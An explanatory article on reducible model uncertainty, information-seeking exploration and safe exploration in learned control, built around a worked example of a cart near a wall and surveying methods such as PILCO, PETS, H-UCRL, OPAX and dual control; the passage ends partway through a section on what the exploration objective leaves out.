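# Reducible model uncertainty, exploration and safety in learned control

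## Learned dynamics models and the uncertainty that data can reduce

A controller is the part of a machine that decides what the machine does next, such as how hard a motor pushes or how far a valve opens. Engineers have traditionally built controllers around equations they wrote down in advance. In learned control, the controller gathers data by acting and uses it to fit a *dynamics model*, a function that predicts the system's next state from its current state and the action taken. Machine-learning researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Model-free methods improve their behaviour directly from experience, without fitting a model of the system.

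Predictions from a learned model go wrong for two reasons. The system may be noisy, so that the same action in the same state leads to slightly different next states, or the controller may not have enough data yet. More data would fix only the second problem. Uncertainty from noise is called *aleatoric* or *irreducible*, and uncertainty from lack of data is called *epistemic* or *reducible*.

Reducible uncertainty gives a controller a reason to experiment. *Active exploration* means choosing actions for the information they will give about the dynamics. Experiments on a real machine have unpredictable results and could damage it, for example by breaking a gearbox. *Safe exploration* means trying to collect informative data while always respecting the safety constraints, even at the start, when the model is least accurate.

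### How a controller learns a model and plans with it

Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, write the system in the standard way:

next state = f(state, action) + noise

The state is a list of numbers such as positions, speeds and angles. The function f is fixed but unknown, and the noise takes a fresh random value at every step. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state. A reward function scores what happens at each step, and the performance of a policy is the total reward it can expect over an episode of fixed length. (Control engineers often minimise a cost instead, which is the same thing with the sign flipped.)

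Learning then runs in a loop. An influential early version is PILCO (Probabilistic Inference for Learning Control), which dates from 2011. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) describes it in full. The controller first applies random control signals and records the results. It fits a dynamics model to all the data recorded so far. It then simulates its policy inside the model, calculates how small changes to the policy's parameters would affect the predicted cost, and adjusts them until the predicted cost stops falling. It runs the new policy on the real system only after these adjustments, and that run produces more data for the next round.

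Almost all of the trial and error happens inside the model, so these methods can learn from very little real experience. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, unstable unicycle robot that learned to race this way. After 11 minutes of real-world interaction, its policy substantially outperformed a conventional nonlinear controller.

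Some systems plan as they run instead of following a fixed policy. In *model predictive control*, the controller searches at every time step for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome, carries out only the first action, and searches again from the state the system has reached.

Most of the theory also assumes a *reset*, meaning that the system returns to a starting state after each episode. Resetting a simulator takes no effort, but a real robot that has fallen over may need a person to pick it up.

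Researchers usually score learning by its *regret*, the performance lost during learning compared with a controller that knew the true dynamics f from the start. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, and the learning controller eventually does about as well as the one that knew f.

Regret counts a crash as just another low score, although it matters more than that to the machine's owner. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, each step yields a reward and a separate cost, which can represent harm such as a crash. The policy must maximise expected total reward while keeping expected total cost within a budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also requires every policy the controller runs *while learning* to stay within the budget under the true dynamics. This requirement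 makes the problem hard because the controller does not know those dynamics. The budget applies to an average over episodes, so an individual episode can still exceed it.

### A cart in front of a wall

A small example illustrates most of these ideas. A cart stands 1 metre from a wall, and a push of size u moves it b·u + w metres towards the wall. The number b is how strongly the cart responds to pushing. It is unknown at first, and learning the dynamics model means learning b. The controller's prior for b is a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The noise w has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 and is drawn anew for each push.

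Bayes' rule gives the updated belief. It is easiest to state in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance. The prior precision of b is 1/0.5² = 4. Each push of size u adds u²/0.1², or 100u². After any number of pushes, then,

precision of b = 4 + 100·Σu²

If the controller applied a push of 0 for a thousand rounds, the cart would jitter by 10 centimetres, but the precision of the estimate of b would still be 4. A push of 0.1 raises the precision to 5, which lowers the standard deviation of b only from 0.5 to 0.45. A push of 0.5 raises the precision to 29 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.19. The controller would need 25 pushes of 0.1 to learn as much, and someone would have to put the cart back each time.

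More data does not reduce the noise of 0.1, so a controller would still miss its target by about 10 centimetres even if b were known to ten decimal places.

Reducible uncertainty therefore falls only where the controller acts, not simply as time passes. In this example, it falls only to the extent that the controller pushes hard enough for the effect of b to stand out from the noise. The precision formula doesn't depend on the outcomes of the pushes, so the controller can calculate before each push how much it will reduce the uncertainty about b. This allows the controller to plan for information.

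### Separating ignorance from noise

*Disentangling Sources of Uncertainty for Active Exploration*, a Cambridge master's thesis by Lines (2019), uses an informal test to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Uncertainty is irreducible if it comes from unknowns that differ each time the controller meets the environment, and reducible if it comes from things the controller could know in principle but currently does not. In the cart example, uncertainty about w is irreducible and uncertainty about b is reducible.

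Turning the test into numbers takes a little probability theory. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, give two ways to do it. Write y for the outcome, x for the state and action, and θ for the unknown parameters of the model (b for the cart, the connection weights for a neural network). The first way uses the law of total variance:

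Var(y) = Var over θ of the mean of y + average over θ of the variance of y

The first term measures the reducible part, which is how much the predicted average varies between plausible models. The second term measures the noise, which is the spread within each model, averaged over the models.

For the cart before any pushes, the formula gives a predictive variance of 0.25u² + 0.01, where the first term comes from uncertainty about b and the second from noise. With a push of 0.1, the terms are 0.0025 and 0.01, so noise accounts for 80% of the variance. With a push of 0.5, they are 0.0625 and 0.01, so uncertainty about b accounts for 86%. The controller's belief about b is the same in both cases, so the choice of action determines which kind of uncertainty dominates the prediction.

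The second way uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Take the entropy of the full prediction, then subtract the average entropy that would remain if θ were known:

H(y | x) − average over θ of H(y | x, θ) = I(y; θ)

The right-hand side is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the parameters. Depeweg and colleagues show that it also equals the *information gain*, which is the expected drop in the entropy of the belief about θ once the controller has observed y. The reducible uncertainty of a prediction therefore equals the value of the corresponding experiment. For the cart, this value is ½·log₂(1 + 25u²) bits, which gives 0.16 bits for a push of 0.1 and 1.43 bits for a push of 0.5.

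The variance formula and mutual information rank experiments identically when all the distributions are Gaussian with the same noise throughout, but they can disagree otherwise. For example, if two plausible models predict the same average outcome but different amounts of noise, the variance formula gives zero reducible uncertainty, while the mutual information is positive because observing a few outcomes would help tell the models apart.

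The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty matters when a controller chooses where to explore. If a patch of floor under the cart is covered in gravel, pushes there have wildly random results. A controller that sought out high *total* uncertainty would head for the gravel and stay there, learning almost nothing. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) warn about this failure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, since irreducible noise has no exploration value. Lines had the same worry about PILCO, which bases its decisions on total uncertainty.

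Depeweg and colleagues tested this on three toy problems. One learner chose new data by mutual information and another by total entropy, for 150 rounds each, and both were scored by the log-likelihood of held-out data, where higher is better. On a simulated two-dimensional system called the wet-chicken, the mutual-information learner scored 1.18 and the total-entropy learner 0.57. On a curve with uneven noise, they scored −1.79 and −1.92. On a third problem, with two-peaked noise, the scores were nearly equal, at −2.04 and −2.06, because reducible uncertainty and total uncertainty were high in the same places. The problems are small and were repeated five times each, but the results suggest that separating reducible uncertainty from noise helps when noise varies from place to place, and makes little difference when total uncertainty is already high where new data would help.

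The wet-chicken system returns the agent to the near edge whenever the agent crosses the far one, so the dynamics near the far edge are harder to learn. The learner's reducible uncertainty was highest in a corner along the far edge, even though another corner had fewer data. How often the controller has visited a state is therefore only a rough guide to how much it has left to learn there.

The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also depends on how well the belief over network weights is approximated. Depeweg and colleagues could not compute this belief exactly, so they approximated it. Some settings of their method split the uncertainty differently from the slower method they treated as the gold standard.

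### Gaussian processes

To quantify reducible uncertainty, a controller has to consider more than one model. Deisenroth and colleagues illustrate the danger of relying on just one. Many different functions can fit the same handful of observed transitions. If the controller picks one, its predictions away from the data are essentially arbitrary, and nothing in the output indicates this. Acting as if the best estimate were exact has a long history in adaptive control, where it is called *certainty equivalence*. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) calls the resulting error model bias and argues that it does the most harm early in learning, when data are scarce and the range of plausible models is vast.

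A *Gaussian process* (GP) avoids the choice by keeping a probability distribution over functions. Two ingredients specify it: a prior mean m(z), which is the best guess before any data, and a kernel k(z, z′), which states how strongly the values of the function at two inputs z and z′ go together. Here z is a state and an action combined. Let Z be the inputs recorded so far, y the outputs, and s² the noise variance. Vignola and colleagues give the updated mean and variance at a new input as

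μ(z) = m(z) + k(z)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ (y − m(Z))

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(z)

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of recorded inputs, k(z) holds those between the new input and each recorded one, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is the prior guess plus a correction, built from the errors that the prior guess made on the data and weighted by similarity. The variance is the prior variance minus whatever the data have removed. As with the cart, the observed outputs y are missing from the variance formula. With the kernel and noise level fixed, σ² depends only on where the controller has been.

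The two kinds of uncertainty are now separate terms, with σ²(z) as the reducible part and s² as the noise. *PILCO*-style controllers estimate both from data, but *PIPPS* (2019) cautions that the learned noise level may not match the system's real noise.

The cart is a GP in disguise. Its prior mean is m(u) = u and its kernel is k(u, u′) = 0.25·u·u′. After one push of 0.1, the variance formula gives

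σ²(u) = 0.25u² − (0.025u)² / (0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.20u²

and the square root of 0.20 is 0.45, the same standard deviation for b as before.

The cart is unusual because a single number governs its response to every push, so even a weak push gives some information about a strong one. PILCO uses a *squared-exponential* kernel, under which similarity fades with distance. A measurement therefore gives little information about inputs more than a few length-scales away, where σ stays near its prior value. Most real machines are closer to this second case. For example, a robot that has only ever walked slowly has learned very little about running.

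### Ensembles of neural networks

Gaussian processes (GPs) work well with small data sets and few dimensions. They work poorly with large data sets, many dimensions, or abrupt changes in the dynamics, such as when a foot hits the ground. Neural networks handle all of these better, but an ordinary network outputs a single prediction with no estimate of its uncertainty.

Chua and colleagues found a simple fix that became very popular. Their 2018 method, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), has each network output a mean and a variance for the next state, and trains it to make the observed transitions as probable as possible. The variance stands for the noise. They then train five such networks, each on its own resampled copy of the data: from N recorded transitions, draw N at random with replacement. Close to the data the networks tend to agree, because the data pin them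 all down. Far away nothing does, and their predictions drift apart. That disagreement stands for the ignorance:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

This is the law of total variance again, with five sampled models in place of the full distribution. Suppose that five networks predict that a push of 0.8 will move the cart 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 metres, each with a noise variance of 0.01. The means have a variance of 0.04, so the total variance is 0.05. The variance of the means is the reducible part, and it makes up four-fifths of the total.

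To plan, PETS starts 20 simulated copies of the system (particles) from the current state and runs each forward under one of the networks. It scores many candidate action sequences this way and executes the first action of the best one. In one of the two variants, each particle keeps the same network for the whole simulation. This keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separable over many steps, because the spread among particles that share a network reflects noise, while the spread between the networks' averages reflects ignorance.

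On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS matched the final performance of two leading model-free methods with 8 and 125 times fewer samples. Chua and colleagues also compared versions of the method to see which components mattered. The full probabilistic ensemble did best on every task except the simplest, balancing a pole on a cart, and a single network without uncertainty estimates did worst. On the pole-balancing task, a GP method was slightly ahead, but it required too much computation to run on the other three.

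These results date from 2018. PETS used its uncertainty only to improve planning, and Chua and colleagues left directed exploration to future work. Frauenknecht and colleagues were still building on the same kind of model, the probabilistic ensemble, in 2026, including for the unicycle robot.

Ensemble disagreement is only a proxy for model uncertainty, however, because training does not force five networks to disagree where all five are wrong. The noise estimates have a similar weakness. Chua and colleagues point out that the variance a network outputs can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data, where a planner most needs it to be accurate.

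### The set of plausible models

Error bars become more useful to a planner once they define a set. Curi and colleagues take every function f that satisfies

|f(state, action) − μ(state, action)| ≤ β·σ(state, action)

for all states and actions. This is the *set of plausible models*: every version of the dynamics that the data and the prior assumptions still allow. The factor β sets how wide the net is. A planner can then be *optimistic* and act as if the most favourable member of the set were true, or *pessimistic* and accept only plans that work out tolerably under the worst one.

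With β = 2, the cart's controller initially treats any b between 0 and 2 as plausible. Ignoring noise, a push of 0.5 could then move the cart anywhere from 0 to 1 metre, and moving 1 metre would take it to the wall. If the controller makes that push and the cart moves exactly 0.5 metres, the plausible range for b narrows to between 0.63 and 1.37.

All of this assumes that the plausible set contains the true dynamics. A model is *calibrated* if its stated error bounds contain the true dynamics as often as claimed. *SOMBRL* (2025) uses a stricter formal version, in which the true function must lie inside the plausible set at every round of learning simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ chosen beforehand. The stricter version matters because an error bar that is right 95% of the time at any single input can still be wrong at some input almost every time, and a planner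 that searches the whole space for good outcomes is quite likely to find that input.

GPs can meet the strict version under conditions. The true dynamics must belong to the family of functions that the kernel can express, and someone must supply a bound B on how complicated they are by the kernel's own measure. Vignola and colleagues then use

β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(d/δ)))

where d is the number of state variables and γ is the largest information gain that the measurements so far could have yielded. For the cart, take pushes of at most 1, δ = 0.05, and an assumption that b lies between 0 and 2, which makes B equal to 2. After a single push the formula gives a β of about 5.4. That's much wider than the 2 or 3 that an engineer might pick by eye. The guarantee costs a good deal of caution, and it still rests on B, which is an assumption about the machine that somebody has to bring to the problem.

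Neural networks have no such theorem. Curi and colleagues state that they are not calibrated in general, though they can be recalibrated by adjusting their error bars afterwards. This matters because the proof in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) that regret grows slower than the number of episodes requires a well-calibrated model. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) makes the same assumption and explains that, without calibration, there is no proof that following the model's reducible uncertainty guides exploration at all. Researchers disagree about how far the error bars of real networks can be trusted.

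### The argument for exploring, and the difficulty

The argument for exploration is that collecting data can remove some of the controller's uncertainty about its system, and that removing it improves control. The controller should therefore choose at least some of its actions for the information they will provide.

The first step is true almost by definition, provided the controller can reach the informative states. The second is an empirical claim, and it holds for the cart. Suppose the task is to move the cart 0.8 metres, stopping just short of the wall. A controller with only its prior belief will push with 0.8, and the cart's final position will have a standard deviation of 0.41 metres. If the controller first makes one trial push of 0.5 and someone puts the cart back, the standard deviation drops to about 0.18 metres, assuming the estimate of b stays near 1. With perfect knowledge of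 b, it would be 0.10 metres.

Ignorance also hurts performance on larger systems. Depeweg and colleagues used a fixed batch of data to optimise policies for a simulator modelled on industrial plants. A policy that ignored the uncertainty did well in the learned model but badly on the simulator itself, with predicted and actual costs diverging after about 20 time steps. Frauenknecht and colleagues call this *model exploitation*, in which the optimiser exploits errors that inflate the predicted return. When Depeweg and colleagues penalised reducible uncertainty, the predictions stayed accurate and the actual cost fell. Their policy avoided what it was ignorant of rather than exploring it, so the experiment shows that ignorance hurts performance but not that exploration is worthwhile. Exploration may bring no benefit at all if it reduces ignorance only about parts of the system that the task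 never visits.

The third step runs into the cart's wall. Here is what a single first push would do, calculated from the prior belief:

| Push u | Std. dev. of distance moved (m) | Information gained (bits) | Std. dev. of b afterwards | Chance of reaching the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | practically none |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.45 | practically none |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.28 | under 0.01% |
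| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.43 | 0.19 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 2.04 | 0.12 | 31% |

The most informative push is also the one whose outcome is hardest to predict. Mutual information is total uncertainty minus noise, so at a given noise level, less predictable actions are more informative, and an action whose outcome is certain provides no information.

An unpredictable action is not necessarily dangerous. If the floor behind the cart is clear and the cart responds the same way in both directions, a push of −0.8 gives the same 2.04 bits with practically no risk of hitting the wall. Exploration is hazardous when the range of plausible outcomes includes harmful ones, and on a complicated machine it can be very hard to tell in advance which actions could cause harm. Vignola and colleagues say that, for a controller with uncertain dynamics, "every interaction with the environment is inherently exploratory"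 and may end in catastrophic failure.

Industrial operators often deal with this problem by not exploring. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper on the same decomposition, gives turbine control as a typical case. Operators restrict exploration to avoid damage, so the learner has to use records from a turbine that is already running. Those records cover only the narrow range of conditions in which the existing controller keeps the turbine, so they leave the reducible uncertainty about other conditions unchanged.

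## The case for steering toward what the model does not know

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum observed that every input to an unfamiliar system both moves the system and produces a measurement that can help the controller move it better later. He called the problem of choosing inputs with both effects in mind *dual control*. *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) equates this problem with what reinforcement-learning researchers now call the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, where exploitation means using current knowledge to get the best result.

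A controller that neglects the second job can stay bad at its task forever, and this is the strongest argument for exploring on purpose. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate it on a system almost identical to the cart. Say the cart has a distance x left to cover in one push, and the controller's belief about b has mean m and standard deviation σ. A certainty-equivalent controller ignores σ and pushes with x/m. A *cautious* controller minimises the expected squared error over its whole belief, which gives

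u = m·x / (m² + σ²)

For a cart 0.8 metres from its target, the certainty-equivalent push is 0.8 and the cautious push is 0.64. But a larger σ makes the cautious push weaker, and a weak push provides little information about b, so σ stays large. With enough initial uncertainty, the controller almost stops acting and learning, which control engineers call the *turn-off phenomenon*.

In the extreme case, nobody knows whether an electrician wired the cart's motor backwards, so m is 0. The cautious push is then 0, which provides no information, so every later push is 0 as well. One firm push in either direction would probably have revealed how the motor was wired. *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) includes simulated tests of the same problem. At the starting belief, the expected effect of every input is zero, so a controller that learned only passively would neither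 act nor learn for the whole run. The dual controller did act, and in one test its belief settled on the truth after about 2 of the 10 units of time, and it brought the state from 5 to 0 by the end.

### Planning over beliefs

Feldbaum's way out was to count what the controller knows as part of the system's state. For the cart, the enlarged state is the position together with the mean and variance of the belief about b. Write V for the lowest total cost the controller can expect from a given point onwards. Then

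V(position, belief) = minimum over u of the average of [cost of this step + V(next position, next belief)]

*Dynamic programming* solves this equation backwards from the last step. The cautious push is optimal on the last step, because no later step can benefit from information. On earlier steps, a stronger push may raise the immediate cost but reduce later costs by more. Klenske and Hennig estimated the average cost of a two-push problem by random sampling and found that it was lowest for first pushes on either side of zero. The right amount of probing follows from the cost of the task, without an added reward for curiosity, and information has value only if it lowers later costs.

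Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a model whose one-parameter case is the cart's. With the cart's numbers, a push of 1 cuts the variance of b from 0.25 to about 0.01, whatever the outcome. The estimate of b changes by a random amount whose variance equals that reduction, about 0.24. On average, the squared estimate plus the variance is therefore the same before and after a push of any size.

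Wang and colleagues use this identity to prove that an optimal policy exists and that standard dynamic-programming algorithms converge to the optimal cost, even when costs can grow without limit. They prove this for a substitute problem that replaces the Gaussian random variable with a simpler one, and they leave the relation between the two problems' solutions to future work. More than sixty years after Feldbaum, researchers are still working out the theory for a system not much more complicated than a cart with an unknown motor.

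Computing the optimum is harder still. A belief about n parameters consists of n means and n(n+1)/2 variances and covariances, so ten unknown parameters add 65 variables to the state. A grid with ten points along each would have 10⁶⁵ cells. In the 2020 continuous-time tests, dynamic programming already worked poorly with three dimensions. Where it ran, its grid was so coarse that its cost was 43.0, against 35.3 for the paper's own method.

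Exact answers exist for special cases. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) derives an explicit formula for a class of systems whose unknowns include whether the input acts forwards or in reverse, as with the badly wired cart. The optimal controller adds a random component to its input when it still needs to explore. For most systems, engineers have to approximate.

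### Optimism as a substitute

Many learned controllers don't plan to gather information. PILCO and PETS pick the policy with the best average performance over the plausible models, which Curi and colleagues call greedy exploitation. This approach suffers from something very like the turn-off phenomenon. For example, suppose a pendulum hangs straight down, and the controller gets a reward only for bringing it near the top and a small penalty each time it uses the motor. While the model is poor, any particular manoeuvre succeeds under only a few of the plausible models, so the average penalty for trying it is larger than the average reward. The policy with the best average performance therefore leaves the motor off, which produces no data about swinging up.

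An optimistic controller searches jointly for a policy and a plausible model that together give the best predicted performance. If the true dynamics are in the plausible set, this prediction is at least as high as the best performance possible on the real system. The controller then runs the policy. If the policy does about as well as predicted, it must be close to optimal. If it falls short, the model was uncertain in some region the policy visited, and the controller now has data from there. Judged by regret alone, the attempt is worthwhile in both cases.

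The trouble is that a plausible model is a whole function, and searching over all of them is usually impossible. Curi and colleagues found a neat way round this with their method, H-UCRL (hallucinated upper-confidence reinforcement learning). They write every plausible model as

next state = μ(state, action) + β·σ(state, action)·η

where η is a number between −1 and 1 for each state variable. It selects a point within the error bars. H-UCRL treats η as an extra control input, a "hallucinated" one, as if the robot had additional motors that could shift each predicted state anywhere within its error bars, free of charge. An ordinary planning algorithm can then optimise the real and hallucinated inputs together. Only the real inputs go to the machine. Where the model is certain, σ is close to zero and the imaginary motors have no effect.

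With β = 2, the cart's predicted movement is u·(1 + η), which can be anything from 0 to 2u. If the task is to cover 0.8 metres with as little effort as possible, the optimistic plan is a push of 0.4 with η = 1, as if b were 2. If the cart then moves only 0.4 metres, the plausible range for b narrows from 0–2 to about 0.55–1.45, so the next plan can no longer use b = 2.

Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with greedy exploitation and with *Thompson sampling*, which draws one plausible model at random for each episode and plans as if it were true. Their main test was swinging up the pendulum. With no penalty for using the motor, all three methods learned the task because random variation in the inputs was enough. At a penalty of 0.1, greedy exploitation succeeded only sometimes. At 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded, with both Gaussian processes and neural-network ensembles.

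H-UCRL also learned faster than the other two on the half-cheetah, at every action penalty including zero. But on two tasks with a simulated robot arm, reaching for a target and pushing an object, all three did equally well. The reward in those tasks rises steadily as the arm gets closer, so it always guides a greedy planner. When the researchers rewarded the arm only near the target, H-UCRL did better than the other two. Optimism seems to help when the reward doesn't indicate what to try, or when the movement is so complicated that this guidance isn't much use.

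The failure of Thompson sampling is a little surprising, since the method has good theoretical support. Curi and colleagues suspect that the ensemble is the cause. Thompson sampling uses one of the ensemble's five networks for the whole episode, and that network may be optimistic in one region and pessimistic in another. H-UCRL only needs reasonable error bars for one step at a time.

For GP models with common kernels, H-UCRL's regret is also guaranteed to grow more slowly than the number of episodes. But the regret bound contains factors raised to the power of the episode length, so it is extremely loose for long episodes.

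### Learning the whole system

H-UCRL explores to solve one task. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2023) introduces OPAX, an algorithm that has no set task. It uses every episode to learn the dynamics, so that an engineer can use the model for whatever tasks come up later.

The ideal policy for an episode would maximise the mutual information between the unknown dynamics f and the measurements. For a single measurement under a GP model, the prediction is a Gaussian with variance σ² + s², and only the noise s² would remain if f were known. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the information gain is

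½·ln(σ² + s²) − ½·ln(s²) = ½·ln(1 + σ²/s²)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. Dividing by s² keeps the formula from rewarding mere noise, provided the noise estimate is right. OPAX adds the terms up over all the steps of an episode and all the state variables, and looks for the policy that maximises the expected total:

Σ over steps, Σ over state variables, of ln(1 + σ²/s²)

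The missing ½ makes no difference to which policy wins.

For one measurement, this is exactly the information gain. For a whole episode it is only an upper bound, because OPAX computes σ before the episode begins, while the measurements within an episode partly repeat each other. Two cart pushes of 1 would count as 3.26 nats under the sum (with the ½ put back), but they yield 1.97. This overcounting matters little to the theory because information gain can't be negative, so when the sum falls to zero, the information gain must be zero too.

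OPAX also has to predict where a policy will take the system, which depends on the dynamics it is trying to learn. Planning with the mean prediction can rule out informative places by mistake. Suppose the mean model wrongly places a shelf just beyond a robot arm's reach. A planner that relies on this model never sends the arm there, so the mistake goes uncorrected. OPAX therefore uses the hallucinated inputs of H-UCRL to plan as if the dynamics were the plausible version that yields the most information. If the shelf might be within reach, the arm tries for it. After each episode, OPAX refits the model to all the data and plans again.

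The convergence theorem limits how much ignorance can remain after N episodes of T steps each. Take the policy that is best at finding leftover uncertainty, and the most uncertain point on its path. If the GP assumptions hold and the noise is Gaussian, the expected variance at that point is, with high probability, at most proportional to

β·T^(3/2)·√(γ/N)

where γ is the largest information gain that N episodes could yield. For common kernels γ grows so slowly that the whole expression shrinks to zero, and the model becomes accurate everywhere the system can go. The guaranteed rate is slow. Leaving aside the growth of β and γ, it takes four times as many episodes to halve the bound on the variance, and sixteen times as many to halve the bound on the standard deviation.

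"Everywhere the system can go" means every combination of state and action that some permitted policy could produce within an episode, including crashes if the machine can crash.

In Sukhija and colleagues' pendulum experiment, random inputs reduced the model's uncertainty more slowly than the information-seeking methods did. To test whether the learned models were useful, the researchers then used them to plan eight tasks on five simulated systems, repeating each experiment with ten random seeds. Information-seeking exploration did considerably better than random exploration. The difference was clearest in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Random inputs almost never produce the right rhythm, and random exploration failed to solve the task.

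OPAX matched H-UCRL on the tasks H-UCRL had trained for, even though OPAX had explored without any reward. On tasks that were new to H-UCRL, such as making a simulated cheetah run backwards, H-UCRL did much worse, presumably because it had only explored the regions relevant to its original task. The hardest test was a robot arm with four movable blocks, 58 state variables in all. After exploring, OPAX had to pick up, throw and flip blocks without further practice. It did at least as well as the best competing methods, though the comparison used only three seeds.

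These results are good evidence that seeking information works better than acting at random. They are weaker evidence for optimistic planning, because methods that sought information without it also performed well, and Sukhija and colleagues describe only slight advantages for OPAX over those methods.

### Learning only what the task needs

Modeling everything takes a lot of effort, and much of the resulting model may be useless. Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson (2023) illustrate this with a small example in *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems*. A system moves along a line and has twelve unknown parameters. Ten of them each affect the motion only within 0.1 of a particular spot. The task is to hold the system at one of those spots, so of these ten parameters, only the one for that spot matters.

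The researchers tried three ways of exploring. Random inputs failed because they rarely produced the sequence needed to reach the target spot. Uniform exploration, which is meant to estimate all twelve parameters equally well, planned its way to the various spots but spent so much time on the nine useless parameters that it also failed to find a good controller. Exploration directed at the task found a nearly optimal one.

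To direct exploration, the algorithm needs to know how much each modelling error would cost. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that when the estimate is close to the truth, the extra cost of acting on it is approximately

errorᵀ · H · error

where H is a matrix of weights that they call the model-task Hessian. Suppose the cart responded to backward pushes with a separate unknown strength c, and the task were to move forward 0.8 metres. If the true b is 1 and the estimate is off by 0.1, the cart misses by about 8 centimetres. In squared error, this gives b a weight of 0.64. The weight of c is zero, since the cart never goes backwards, and learning it would be a waste of time.

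The true H depends on the unknown dynamics, so the algorithm works in rounds of increasing length. In each round, it estimates H from the current model, searches for exploration policies that reduce the uncertainty in the heavily weighted parameters, runs them, and refits the model. At the end, it acts as if the final estimate were exact. The extra cost falls in proportion to 1/T after T episodes, and Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, under somewhat stronger conditions, no other method could improve on this by more than a constant factor once T is large. Certainty equivalence is therefore a good way to use a model, though it doesn't supply the data needed to build one.

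The result requires strong conditions. The engineer must already know which features the dynamics depend on, leaving only their coefficients to learn, and some mixture of permitted exploration policies must be able to excite all those features. An earlier paper, *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021), proves similar results for linear systems. The case for careful planning is weaker there, because random inputs eventually reveal every parameter of a linear system, whereas in a nonlinear system they may never reach the states that matter.

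The choice between the two kinds of exploration depends mostly on how many tasks the machine will have. OPAX's general model is useful for a warehouse arm that will face new objects every month, but not for a pump with one task. Directed exploration should also visit fewer strange states, which is an advantage on real hardware. But it offers no protection when learning the critical parameter is itself dangerous. For example, learning how strongly the cart responds is dangerous when the target is close to the wall.

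### Curiosity as part of the reward

Early "curiosity" methods in machine learning encouraged a learner to reach unfamiliar states by rewarding prediction error. Plan2Explore, which Sekar and colleagues published in 2020, instead rewarded disagreement within an ensemble of models. Sukhija and colleagues recount in their OPAX paper that Sekar's team connected this reward to mutual information and reported the best results of the time on several high-dimensional tasks. Plan2Explore came with much less theory than OPAX.

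Methods of this kind usually explore first and turn to the task later. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024) argue in *MaxInfoRL* that a fixed exploration phase followed by pure exploitation cannot guarantee slowly growing regret, even on very simple problems. MaxInfoRL combines exploration and exploitation throughout. It samples each action with a probability that rises with both the reward the learner expects and the information the action would provide. The method uses an ensemble of dynamics models only to estimate this information, so it can be added to ordinary model-free learning.

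It is hard to decide how much information is worth in units of reward. MaxInfoRL adjusts this weight automatically by requiring the current policy to gain at least as much information as a slowly updated copy of itself. It did best overall across the benchmarks, including pendulum and walking tasks with a penalty for large actions. A competing method that also tuned its weight automatically soon reduced it to zero and stopped exploring. MaxInfoRL was slightly slower than the method it builds on at keeping a simulated humanoid standing, a task that needs very little exploration. Its regret guarantee covers only bandit problems, where actions have no lasting effect on the state.

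*SOMBRL* brings the bonus back to model-based control, where it turns out to be a form of optimism. The planner uses the mean prediction and maximises

Σ over steps of (reward + λ·‖σ‖)

A policy's return under the mean model can differ from its true return, but only by an amount proportional to the uncertainty along its path. If λ is large enough, the bonus covers the largest possible underestimate, so the predicted return plus the bonus is at least the true return. H-UCRL's hallucinated inputs also achieved this, but with much more computation. A simulated humanoid with 21 inputs and 67 state variables would need 88 inputs under H-UCRL, and even on small problems H-UCRL took about three times as much computing time as the bonus method.

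*SOMBRL* also reports a hardware test in which a radio-controlled car had to learn a parking manoeuvre that involved drifting, with a reward that gave very little guidance along the way. The car learned the manoeuvre in 20 episodes with the uncertainty bonus, but only one of five attempts worked without it. In the other four, the car learned to stay at the starting position, which is the turn-off phenomenon. In simulation, a more informative reward removed the difference between the two methods, as it had with the robot arm. Practitioners also have to choose λ or tune it automatically, because the experiments do not use the value from the theory.

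### What the objective leaves out

The cart is an easy problem for OPAX because harder pushes are more informative, so it chooses the hardest one available. If the limit is 1, that push cuts the standard deviation of b to 0.098 and gains ½·ln 26 = 1.63 nats, compared with 0.11 for a push of 0.1. A second push of 1 would add only 0.34 nats.

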